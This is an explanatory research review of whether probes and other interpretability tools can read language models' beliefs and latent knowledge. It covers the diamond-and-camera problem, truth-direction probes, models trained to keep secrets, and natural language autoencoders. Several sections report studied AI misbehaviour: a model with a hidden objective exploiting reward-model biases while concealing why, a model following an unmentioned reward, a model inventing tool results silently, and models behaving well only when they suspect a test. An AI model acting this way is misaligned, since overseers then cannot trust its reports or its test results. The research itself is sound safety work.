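Levinson started from a public SAE with 16,384 directions that Google DeepMind had trained on layer 20 of the model. After grouping these directions by subspace as before, Levinson used a neural network to describe each promising group's activations as mixtures of a few extreme points, with the proportions serving as coordinates. In a real belief geometry, the extreme points would be the hidden states and the coordinates would be their probabilities. Thirteen groups looked enough like a simplex to test further, eleven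 with three corners and two with four.

A triangle can also appear without representing a belief state. Suppose one SAE direction is active on casual writing, another on instructions and a third on technical prose. Their activations will spread towards three corners, and a triangle will fit them, even if the model never represents how likely each kind of text is. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact because the directions cover different regions of the space, like tiles.

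To rule out the possibility that the triangle is an artefact, Levinson used simple linear models to predict the log-probabilities that Gemma gave to 50 possible next tokens. For each group, one model used the coordinates, and the others each used one of the group's SAE directions. The coordinates should predict better than the best single direction if Gemma represents a mixture, but not if the triangle is an artefact.

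Levinson ran the test once on activations near the corners and once on those in the interior. The interior matters more because that is where an uncertain belief would lie. Five of the thirteen candidates passed at least one test, and two passed both. For comparison, Levinson also sorted the SAE directions into random groups. Three of these groups looked enough like a simplex to be tested, and none of them passed either test.

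Levinson calls this contrast the central result, but it rests on only three random groups. If they were just as likely to pass as the real candidates, there would still be a 23% chance that all three would fail. The test is also lenient because it compares a triangle's coordinates, which contain two independent numbers and draw on as many as 26 directions, with a single direction. Any good summary of several directions might pass. In the candidate with the most consistent advantage, the coordinates accounted for 61% of the variation near the corners and the best single direction for 54%. Levinson could not find a clear meaning for this candidate's corners, and acknowledges that the group may combine several distinctions that have nothing to do with a single belief.

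Levinson also tried to steer the model from one corner to another. A language model read examples for each corner and wrote a description of it, and another language model judged whether the steered text matched the description of the target. Scores for the eight eligible candidates ranged from 0.12 to 0.42. The random groups scored 0.15, 0.27 and 0.36, and the best of them beat seven of the eight candidates.

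Five candidates had a predictive advantage, but only one of them was eligible for steering, because the corners of the other four had no sufficiently recognisable descriptions. The eligible candidate had a steering score above those of all the random groups.

The corners of this candidate seem to correspond to writing in the third, first and second person. Steering worked best between the third and first person. The second-person corner is doubtful because the judging model recognised text from it only 7% of the time, although most of the examples near any corner were near that one. The candidate's coordinates had a predictive advantage only near the corners. In the interior, they predicted better than the best direction for just 16% of tokens, so there is no sign that intermediate positions represent intermediate degrees of belief.

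Grammatical person is also largely visible in the text. A model may need to record that a passage says "I" even when there is no uncertainty about it. Levinson describes the results as preliminary evidence and accepts that such surface features could explain them.

### What no study has shown

In the toy experiments, researchers worked out a belief geometry and then found it in the network. Nobody has yet done this for a pretrained language model reading ordinary text. It would require an independent way to compute the correct beliefs about a variable in the text, and evidence that the activations match those beliefs from token to token. Because a probe that only recognises clear cases is an ordinary classifier, the match would matter most in contexts where the correct belief is uncertain.

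There is also no evidence that the activations of pretrained models separate contexts that have the same next-token probabilities but different probabilities for later tokens. This separation was the best support for the theory in small transformers. Li and colleagues come nearest to testing it in large models, but they track changes in answers and don't look for a geometry.

None of these studies examined the activations of a model with more than 32 billion parameters. The variables they studied were things like the mean of a list, flight preferences or the mood of a story, and no one has found a belief geometry for a model's own circumstances.

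The two studies closest to the original theory each propose a next step. Levinson calls for collections of text in which people can reliably label the hidden variable at each point. The ring experiment study suggests choosing a variable such as syntax, using a model's training text to estimate how it changes, and predicting the geometry before looking for it. This would be possible with OLMo, a family of models with public training data.

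## Does a model use the belief that a probe reads?

A linear probe can read a belief that the rest of the network doesn't use, or that it gets from another part of the activations. To predict a model's behavior from its beliefs, we need to know whether the model uses what the probe reads.

Suppose a network tracks the probability that its generator is in the zero state, and its activations consist of two numbers, a signal and an echo. The signal equals the correct belief give or take 0.05, and the network's prediction depends on it alone. The echo is exactly the correct belief divided by 100, and the network does not use it. The two are strongly correlated because both follow the correct belief.

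Ordinary regression will give the signal a weight of zero and the echo a weight of 100, which recovers the belief perfectly. Suppose a researcher then tries to raise the belief from 20% to 70% with the smallest change that moves the probe's reading that far. This adds 0.005 to the echo and leaves the signal unchanged, so the probe reads 70% but the network's prediction doesn't change. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the belief. A probe on the signal would have been less accurate, but moving the signal would have changed the prediction.

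A probe's accuracy doesn't always match how much the model uses the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied an image model trained to count objects. In its final layers, a probe could read the count from the activations at an object's position with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse at the same positions, yet replacing the activations could change the answer.

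### Moving the belief in the original Mess3 network

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) returned to the transformer in which Shai and colleagues had found the Mess3 fractal. Mess3 suits this test because the right prediction can be calculated exactly for any belief. They ran the network on all 9,840 sequences of up to eight tokens and recorded the activations just before the output.

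They fitted one probe by ordinary regression, which only minimises the error, and others by ridge regression, which also penalises large weights (a form of regularisation). For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which part of the activations to swap between contexts to produce the correct predictions, regardless of how well anything can be decoded.

The researchers started near each corner of the triangle and moved the activations towards 496 target beliefs, each time making the smallest change that would make the probe read the target belief. They then compared the network's next-token probabilities with those the target belief implies.

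| Method | Mean squared error in reading the belief | Mean squared error in the prediction after an edit | Angle from the DAS directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Best ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

The unregularised probe was about 40 times better at reading the belief and about 100 times worse at changing it. The beliefs it read formed a nearly perfect triangle, but edits along its directions had almost no effect on the output. Edits using the ridge probe and DAS mostly worked, but the beliefs they read formed visibly distorted triangles.

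The explanation lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

w = c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the activations and the belief, s² is the variance of the activations, n is the number of contexts and λ is the size of the penalty. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero. A component with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.1 then gets a weight of 0.1. A component with a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of only 0.00001 gets a weight of 10. If λ/n is 0.001, the busy component keeps its weight almost unchanged, while the weight of the quiet one drops to about 0.01.

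The smallest edit that changes a probe's reading mostly changes the components with the largest weights. In the Mess3 network, 91.5% of the unregularised probe's squared weight was on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. Values along that direction differ by about a billionth, so it may contain little more than rounding error.

In a sample of contexts, every direction has some covariance with the belief by chance. Chance can't explain the covariance here because the data included every context, and Emneby and colleagues leave its source open. Testing on new data didn't reveal the problem either. When they fitted the probes on 80% of the contexts, the unregularised probe was still about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on the other 20%, and edits along its directions still had no effect.

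Both probes' readings are close to the correct belief on ordinary contexts, so the failed edits don't mean that the unregularised probe's readings are wrong. The failed edits also don't mean that the network ignores the belief. In Mess3, the belief and the next-token probabilities contain the same information, and these activations feed straight into the output. Edits along some direction at this point in the network were therefore expected to work, as the ridge probe's did. That success doesn't show that earlier layers use the belief, for instance to update it.

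A test on the birth years of famous people in Llama-2-7B gave a similar but weaker result. The researchers replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with a second person's, then measured the squared error between the predicted decade and the second person's actual decade of birth. The error was 13.7 both without an edit and with the unregularised probe, 7.1 with the best ridge probe and 6.4 with DAS, so even the good directions gave only partial control. Here, testing on new data did reveal a problem with the unregularised probe, whose reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38.

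Emneby and colleagues chose their ridge penalty from about a dozen candidates by the effect of edits rather than by decoding accuracy, and they recommend this method. The ridge probe's low error after edits therefore partly reflects that choice. Its closeness to DAS is better evidence, because they trained each candidate probe only to decode.

### Stricter tests for hidden states

A probe can also score well on a network that has learned nothing. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained fifteen small transformers on HMMs with four hidden states and six tokens. The HMMs moved between states in the same way but differed in how clearly the tokens revealed the state. In the easy version, three of the states each emitted one token at least 72% of the time. In the hard version, no state emitted any token more than 25% of the time.

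Linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.93 in the easy version, 0.85 in the medium and 0.78 in the hard. But probes on untrained transformers and on a plain record of the last four tokens did about as well. Training made a much larger difference in Ray and colleagues' experiment with two Mess3 sources.

X therefore tests more than whether a proposed state can be decoded. An algorithm sorts the activations into four clusters and matches each cluster to a hidden state. On new sequences, the activations should then move between clusters with the generator's transition probabilities. Replacing an activation with another from the same cluster should change the prediction less than replacing it with one from a different cluster. Setting the activation to a cluster's average should produce the token probabilities of the matching state. The table gives the results as Kullback–Leibler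 (KL) divergences, which are zero when two distributions are identical.

| Test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in transition probabilities, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Error in transition probabilities, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Extra change in the prediction when the replacement comes from a different cluster | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |
| Error after forcing the right state | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
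| Error after forcing a wrong state | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

Only the medium networks pass every test. The easy networks respond correctly to replacing and forcing, but their transition probabilities are hardly better than an untrained network's, so the probabilities aren't evidence of learning. In the hard networks, forcing the right state works no better than forcing a wrong one.

The result in the hard case is weaker evidence against belief states than it seems. Given X's emission probabilities, an observer who knew the hidden state exactly would predict tokens only about 0.02 nats better than one who ignored the context. X stopped training when a network came within 0.02 nats of the ideal observer, so networks in the hard case could finish without learning to track anything. X also tested for four separate states, and a network that tracked a continuous belief perfectly could fail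 those tests because uncertain beliefs don't form four separate clusters.

### Language models prompted with HMM sequences

Dai and colleagues gave sequences from 75 HMMs to twelve pretrained models, which ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to work out each unfamiliar HMM from the prompt alone. As the prompts grew longer, most models' predictions approached those of an ideal observer who knows the HMM.

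Their probe avoids the problem in the Mess3 network by using ridge regression and reading only the principal components along which the activations vary most. In Qwen3-1.7B, 243 components were enough to recover the belief about a three-state HMM almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards.

To test whether the model uses the belief, the researchers ran it on one sequence and changed the activation at the last token using values from another sequence. They replaced the whole vector, replaced only its main components, or made the smallest change that would lead the probe to read the other sequence's belief. They then counted how often the model's top prediction matched the one that belief implies.

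The results depended on the HMM. In the "belief-dominated" regime, the hidden state changes slowly and the tokens are noisy, so a good predictor has to combine evidence from many tokens. In the "observation-dominated" regime, the latest token is nearly enough to identify the state.

All three kinds of edit worked in the later layers in both regimes. In the belief-dominated regime, the probe already read the belief well in the first three layers, but even replacing the whole vector there failed, probably because later layers can use attention to retrieve the evidence again from the unedited tokens.

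The researchers also looked for the predictions of a bigram rule, which considers only the latest token. A probe could read these predictions easily in both regimes. Editing them steered the model in the observation-dominated regime, where the rule is nearly optimal, but had essentially no effect in the belief-dominated regime, so the model relied on them only in the first.

The algorithm that best explained the edits across both regimes was a "soft n-gram", which combines the last few tokens using weights learned from the prompt. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate inference over a limited window and don't carry out the exact belief update. If so, a probe for the correct belief reads something close but not identical to what the model computes. However, the comparison somewhat favours the soft n-gram, because its edited quantity is a set of scores for the next token,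 which is nearly what the model's last layers have to produce, whereas the ideal observer's is a set of probabilities for hidden states.

The most extreme case was OLMo-2-1B, where a probe recovered the correct belief with a high R², but every kind of edit failed, including replacing the whole vector with one from another sequence. After the last layer, that vector fully determines the output, so replacing it must reproduce the model's own prediction for the other sequence. If the output doesn't match the belief, the model's original prediction didn't match it either. The OLMo models were indeed the worst at predicting these sequences. A probe can therefore recover the correct belief from a model whose predictions don't reflect it.

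### Better beliefs without better recommendations

In their flight-recommendation task, Tsvilodub and colleagues found no relationship between how close a model's decoded belief was to the correct one and how good its preferences among the flights were. If the model acted on the belief that the probe decodes, one might expect its preferences to be worse in conversations where that belief was less accurate. A separate probe, which decoded the model's preferences among the three flights, did track the quality of its behaviour.

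They caution that this "is not evidence that the belief does not matter". The models mostly fail when the flights are almost equally good, and even a model with an accurate belief can easily pick the wrong one then. A model with a poor belief can still pick the right flight when it is clearly better than the others. So even if the belief drives the recommendation, errors in the two need not coincide. The better result for the preferences is also unsurprising, because the researchers decoded them at the point where the model is about to answer.

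Interventions were more informative. The researchers edited the belief and checked whether the model's recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it shouldn't. Both kinds of case counted equally, so a model that never changed its answer would score 50%. The version of Gemma trained on an ideal assistant's recommendations scored 77%, and the version trained on users' actual choices scored 52%. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect.

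This effect required editing eight layers and a run of more than thirty tokens at once. In the upper layers, a probe could still read the belief, but editing it no longer worked. The effect also appeared in a Llama model but was close to chance in a Qwen model.

The researchers then put the decoded beliefs into the exact formula for the best flight. For the version trained on users' choices, the formula's picks matched the ideal assistant's 78% of the time, while the model's own picks matched 69% of the time. The model's activations therefore contained useful information that it didn't fully act on. For the other version, the gap was only two percentage points.

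### Tests to run before relying on a reading

How much evidence a reading needs depends on its use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an accurate probe supports only a claim about correlation. An intervention supports a claim about its effect under the conditions tested, but doesn't show that the researcher has found the model's mechanism. An accurate reading may be enough to decide which conversations a person should check, but not to predict that the model will act on the belief.

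The difference also appears in truthfulness probes, which are closer to safety uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split such a probe into SAE directions in a version of Gemma-2-9B instructed to answer deceptively. Only 12 of the 100 directions that best matched the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing directions that were high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number that were high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

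Taken together, these studies suggest that a belief reading should pass six tests before anyone relies on it to predict behaviour:

1. It is accurate on new contexts, including those where the correct belief is uncertain.
2. It is clearly more accurate than the same kind of probe on an untrained network, on the last few tokens or on the next-token probabilities.
3. Editing the activations along the probe's directions changes the output by as much as the new belief implies, and leaves it alone when the new belief implies no change.
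4. Random edits of the same size don't have this effect, and the edit doesn't move the output further than replacing the whole activation would.
5. The edit also changes predictions about later tokens in the way the new belief implies.
6. The results hold in other models and on other kinds of input.

Comparing an edit with replacing the whole activation guards against edits that work for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an edit can produce the expected behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that directions learned by DAS often move the output further than replacing the entire activation, three times as far in one small model. This happens when the rest of the activation would have pushed the output in the opposite direction. Most of the excess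 disappeared when they trained DAS to match the network's actual effect instead of rewarding larger effects. Emneby and colleagues trained DAS to match the correct prediction, so their reference point is less prone to this problem.

The test on later tokens matters most for belief states, which are supposed to determine predictions about the whole future. Emneby, X and Dai and their colleagues measured only the next token. Tsvilodub and colleagues came closest to testing later tokens. They edited the belief after the fourth round of flights and measured the recommendation in the fifth.

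A reading that fails an intervention test may still be correct. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a failed test means only that the model has not been shown to use the information by the route tested, and the model might use it by another route.

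## Would reading beliefs reveal what a model knows but does not say?

A model's answers depend on what training rewarded as well as on what the model knows, so reading its beliefs might work better than asking it. That depends on why eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is hard.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), is the standard statement of the problem. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system considers many possible sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out the one whose predicted footage people like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the predicted footage. A sequence that ends with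 the diamond gone and a convincing fake in front of the camera would score well.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the part of the system that predicts the footage must in some sense know about the fake, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. They would rather ask this predictor whether the diamond is really there than rely on adding more cameras, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool all of them. They consider adding a "reporter", a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation to answer questions. People would train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answers.

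Two very different reporters could do well in this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the footage. If people label the training situations correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

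Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, and the training method does not favor any one of the systems that perform optimally in training, the result may be a system that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every optimal system simulates the evaluator.

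One response is to use the simulation. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), the researchers vary the quality of oversight during training and condition the model on it, so that in deployment they can ask for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. But no ideal evaluator produced any of the training labels, so the model has to extrapolate in a way the labels don't determine.

The theorem applies to methods that give feedback only on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability as future work, so methods that read a model's beliefs might seem to fall outside the theorem.

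### Two beliefs that fit the same labels

To make the problem concrete, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor performs Bayesian inference over a network of linked variables. It takes the actions and the first part of the footage as given, then computes the probabilities of everything else, including where the diamond is. Those probabilities are a belief state. A researcher could therefore try to read the belief about the diamond with a linear probe instead of using the reporter.

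But a good predictor may also have a belief about what a person would say. A language model needs one, because what people say is part of what it predicts. The table gives both beliefs for an imaginary model in four situations.

| Situation | Belief that the diamond is there | Belief that a viewer would say it is there | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Open theft | 1% | 1% | 1% |
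| Theft with an obvious fake | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Theft with a convincing fake | 2% | 97% | 50% |

People can reliably label only the first three situations, where the two beliefs are equal. A probe that reads the belief about the diamond fits these labels perfectly, but so does one that reads the belief about the viewer or any weighted average of the two beliefs. The labels can't distinguish these probes because they differ only in the fourth situation, which is the most important one.

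The choice between them then depends on details unrelated to truth. Suppose the model stores the two beliefs along separate directions, and the belief about the viewer varies twice as strongly in the activations. Ridge regression with a small penalty favors the smallest weights that fit, so the resulting probe takes 80% of its reading from the belief about the viewer and 20% from the belief about the diamond. For the convincing fake, the probe gives a 78% chance that the diamond is there, although the model's own belief is 2%. Testing the probe on more situations of the first three kinds would not reveal the problem. Intervening might not reveal it either, because editing the activations along the probe's direction changes both beliefs at once.

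It would help if the model kept the two beliefs in separate subspaces, as small transformers did with the independent parts of their data. A researcher who found both subspaces would at least know that there were two candidates. But the model may not separate them, because a viewer's opinion usually follows the facts, so the two beliefs aren't independent.

Even if the beliefs were in separate subspaces, researchers would have to work out which one was the model's own. The geometry would not help, since each belief is a point on a line between "there" and "not there". The researchers could stage a theft, leave a convincing fake in the object's place, and see which belief moves toward "not there". This would rule out the belief about an ordinary viewer, but not a belief about what a better-informed person would say, such as one of the researchers who staged the theft.

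Another approach relies on belief states being defined by what they imply for later observations. The belief about the diamond should affect the model's predictions of what an insurer will find on opening the vault, while the belief about the viewer should affect its predictions of the viewer's remarks. A researcher could edit each belief in turn and see which predictions change. This test is probably the most useful thing the belief-state view adds to telling the two beliefs apart. It works only if the researcher knows which later events depend on the truth, and people may not know that about a plan they can't understand.

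### A belief about the text or a view of what is true

A belief state is a set of probabilities over whatever generates the text, whereas a belief in the everyday sense is a view about what is true. The two would largely match if honest, well-informed people wrote all text, but many authors are mistaken and some are lying.

Suppose the next sentence of a text will say whether the diamond is in the vault. Its author knows the truth with probability q, and otherwise repeats a rumour that the diamond is there. If the predictor gives a probability of p to the diamond being there, the chance that the sentence says so is

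qp + (1 − q)

When q is 90% and p is 2%, this chance is about 12%. When q is 1%, the chance is at least 99% whatever p is, so working out where the diamond is barely improves the predictor's accuracy. The truth is useful for prediction only as far as it affects what people write. Further training that rewards correct answers increases a model's incentive to track the truth, but it also creates an incentive to track what the graders will accept.

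Smolin and Wilder study belief in the everyday sense, using only models' behaviour. They tested models on three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher result. They collected 500 cases for each question and gave each model 16 prompts per case. They asked for a probability in some prompts and a decision in others, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. From some of the answers, they inferred the model's degree of belief in each case as a single number, then used it to predict the other answers.

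For the most capable models, a single number inferred from all the other answers ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the held-out answers. The probability these models gave when asked directly had more than 90% of the inferred number's predictive power. Weaker models were often more reluctant to act when the prompt described the same decision as a bet, but the most capable models showed little of this effect.

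A model's belief about a case was not entirely fixed, though. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came first. A belief in this sense therefore depends partly on the particular conversation, as a belief state does.

A behavioural test can also detect knowledge that a model leaves out of its report. Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that if a stated probability reflects everything relevant the model knows, the model's decision should add no information about the truth. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of kidney disease but recommends a test for only some of them. If those patients turn out to have the disease more often than the others, the model used information that it did not report. Smolin and Wilder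 ran a similar check on the beliefs they inferred and found that capable models' decisions usually added little information beyond those beliefs.

Asking a capable model seems to work well when it has no reason to hide anything. But consistency can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. A model that always reported what a doctor would conclude, and acted on it, would pass both tests even if its activations contained a better diagnosis.

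### The search for a truth direction

The first well-known attempt to read knowledge from activations without labels was contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced. The method turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe assigns the first text a probability p⁺ of being true and the second a probability p⁻. Training minimises

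[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The second rules out the easy solution of giving both a probability of ½. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a model's activations other than its knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the conditions of contrast-consistent search equally well. For example, a probe could track only whether a question has an even number of letters. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities it gives to the answers "yes" and "no", it could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for even questions and the reverse for odd ones, and its loss would be zero. In practice, the property the probe finds depends on which is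 most prominent in the activations.

They confirmed this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of the review held by a character called Alice, who was described as an expert. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

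The true sentiment was still visible in Chinchilla's activations, but it was less prominent than Alice's opinion. This is the same problem the table shows, but in a real model and with Alice in place of the viewer. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

Researchers then began deliberately training models to give answers that contradicted their knowledge. Mallen, Belrose and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without Bob could often recover the right answer when the model gave the wrong one. A model's knowledge can therefore remain readable even if its output contradicts it. But the researchers had correct labels for training the probes, and the errors followed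 a simple artificial rule.

### Models that keep secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of models to conceal what they know. One gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The third answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various tools.

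Tools that read activations generally improved the auditor's guesses. They usually did not help when applied to the original models, which had no secret, so the tools were detecting something that the training had added. But the most effective methods used only the models' inputs and outputs, and led the models to reveal the secret in their text. In two of the three settings, these methods succeeded more than 90% of the time.

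Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations at that point. This fits the theory of belief states, in which a predictor needs to track only what affects later tokens. A refusal is the same whatever the secret word is, so a model about to refuse doesn't need to track the word. The word is still stored in the weights, where a probe on the activations can't find it.

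The experiments also show how easily a test like this can be made too simple. In an earlier draft, the researchers had trained two of the models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the tools look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated data. Knowledge that a model picks up during ordinary training may be even harder to find.

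In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) improved on these results by training "oracles", language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training used about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions and yes-or-no questions about texts. Although none of the examples came from models with secrets, an oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

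The oracles matched or beat the best input-output methods on two of the three secrets. But an oracle that misses the secret word four times out of five can't rule out that a model is withholding information. The oracles were also trained on questions with known answers, so the problem of labels applies to them too. An oracle trained to answer "Is this statement true?" on statements people can check may have learned to report what people would say.

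### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed them at Anthropic and described them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA consists of two language models. The first describes an activation in words, and the second is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both first learn from summaries of texts, and later training rewards them for accurate reconstruction. The tested NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

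One test of the method used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training data included invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why it did so. An AI auditor with access to an NLA could find the reason without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

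Some of the descriptions named the invented study, although the text used to train the NLA never mentioned it. But the NLA had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained this knowledge. It is hard to tell how much came from the activations and how much from its weights. The descriptions also depended on the layer: those from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

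Another experiment tested whether the output depends on what an NLA describes. According to the prompt, even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description of one activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A change in a random direction had less effect. The description had therefore captured something that the model's choice depended on.

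However, a false description can still allow accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. The source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description said that someone's "actual full name" was Kristopher Ellis and then offered two other names. All three were wrong, but the description still conveyed that the text was about a person's real name.

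Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. Another model, shown only an NLA's description, could pick the text's continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Yet between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported by the text or contradicted it. When the researchers trained their own NLAs on three open models, such claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

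These figures probably overstate the problem for ELK. If an NLA correctly reported something that the model had inferred but the text did not imply, the claim would count as unsupported. But invented names are not inferences, and people cannot check a claim about what the model thinks the way they can check a claim about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting general themes more than details, especially themes that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

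*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that NLAs can reveal what a model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to estimate the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. They phrased each request in 32 ways, and with almost every phrasing, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

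All three facts concern whoever produced the text, so they are beliefs in the first sense. They help to predict the next word, but training has probably given the model little practice in stating them. This is what one would expect from the theory of belief states, although the experiment doesn't test for a belief geometry. The advantage may disappear in stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was with the descriptions, which leaves less for an NLA to add.

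Another of their tests involves something closer to dishonesty. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to look something up with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it made up a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as fake. Such phrases were much more common in some training runs than in others. With more training, descriptions became less informative about a book's period even as reconstruction improved, perhaps because this information contributed little to rebuilding the activation.

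### The part of ELK that belief states can help with

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would be much closer to solving the problem or to understanding what makes it difficult. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on other work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, describes the current plan as estimating from a model's weights how often it would behave catastrophically, without having to observe that behavior in tests.

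Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of the plan closest to the vault. It would flag an output that looks good for the wrong reason, such as footage of a diamond that comes from a fake. The researcher says this work is mostly on hold because nobody has managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture. The researcher also believes probes can withstand deliberate concealment only if people monitor the model throughout training, since the finished weights could in principle obscure how the model works. A belief probe fitted to a finished model would not meet that condition.

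Christiano and colleagues find it intuitive that the predictor knows about the fake. The theory of belief states adds a condition for when that knowledge should be there to read. According to the theory, an optimal recursive predictor has to distinguish two situations only if they lead to different observations. Suppose the fake is perfect and permanent, and the predictor's only task is to predict the footage. A safe diamond and a stolen one then lead to the same footage forever, so the predictor can treat them as the same situation, and its activations need not contain any belief about the diamond.

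If the fake occasionally flickers, or if the training data includes the insurer's report, distinguishing the two situations helps the predictor make accurate predictions. Developers could therefore make a model more likely to hold readable knowledge of a fact by training it to predict more of that fact's consequences.

The theory doesn't help to choose between the direct translator and the human simulator, because good prediction involves accurate beliefs about a person's opinion as well as about the diamond. It also doesn't translate the model's concepts into human ones. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that has no variable for "in the vault" and instead represents what is at each point in space. The translation is simple for a diamond, because someone can check which points lie inside the vault. Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the system and its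 developers describe the world with the same variables. They note that it is unclear what an honest answer would be about something that has no counterpart in the system's model of the world.

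## Could it show that a model suspects it is being tested?

A model may know it is being tested and not say so. Developers use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, assuming it will behave the same way in real use. If the model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the results are misleading. Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab, warns that a model capable of deception could appear benign in tests and act differently once deployed. It expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model said too often that it was being evaluated.

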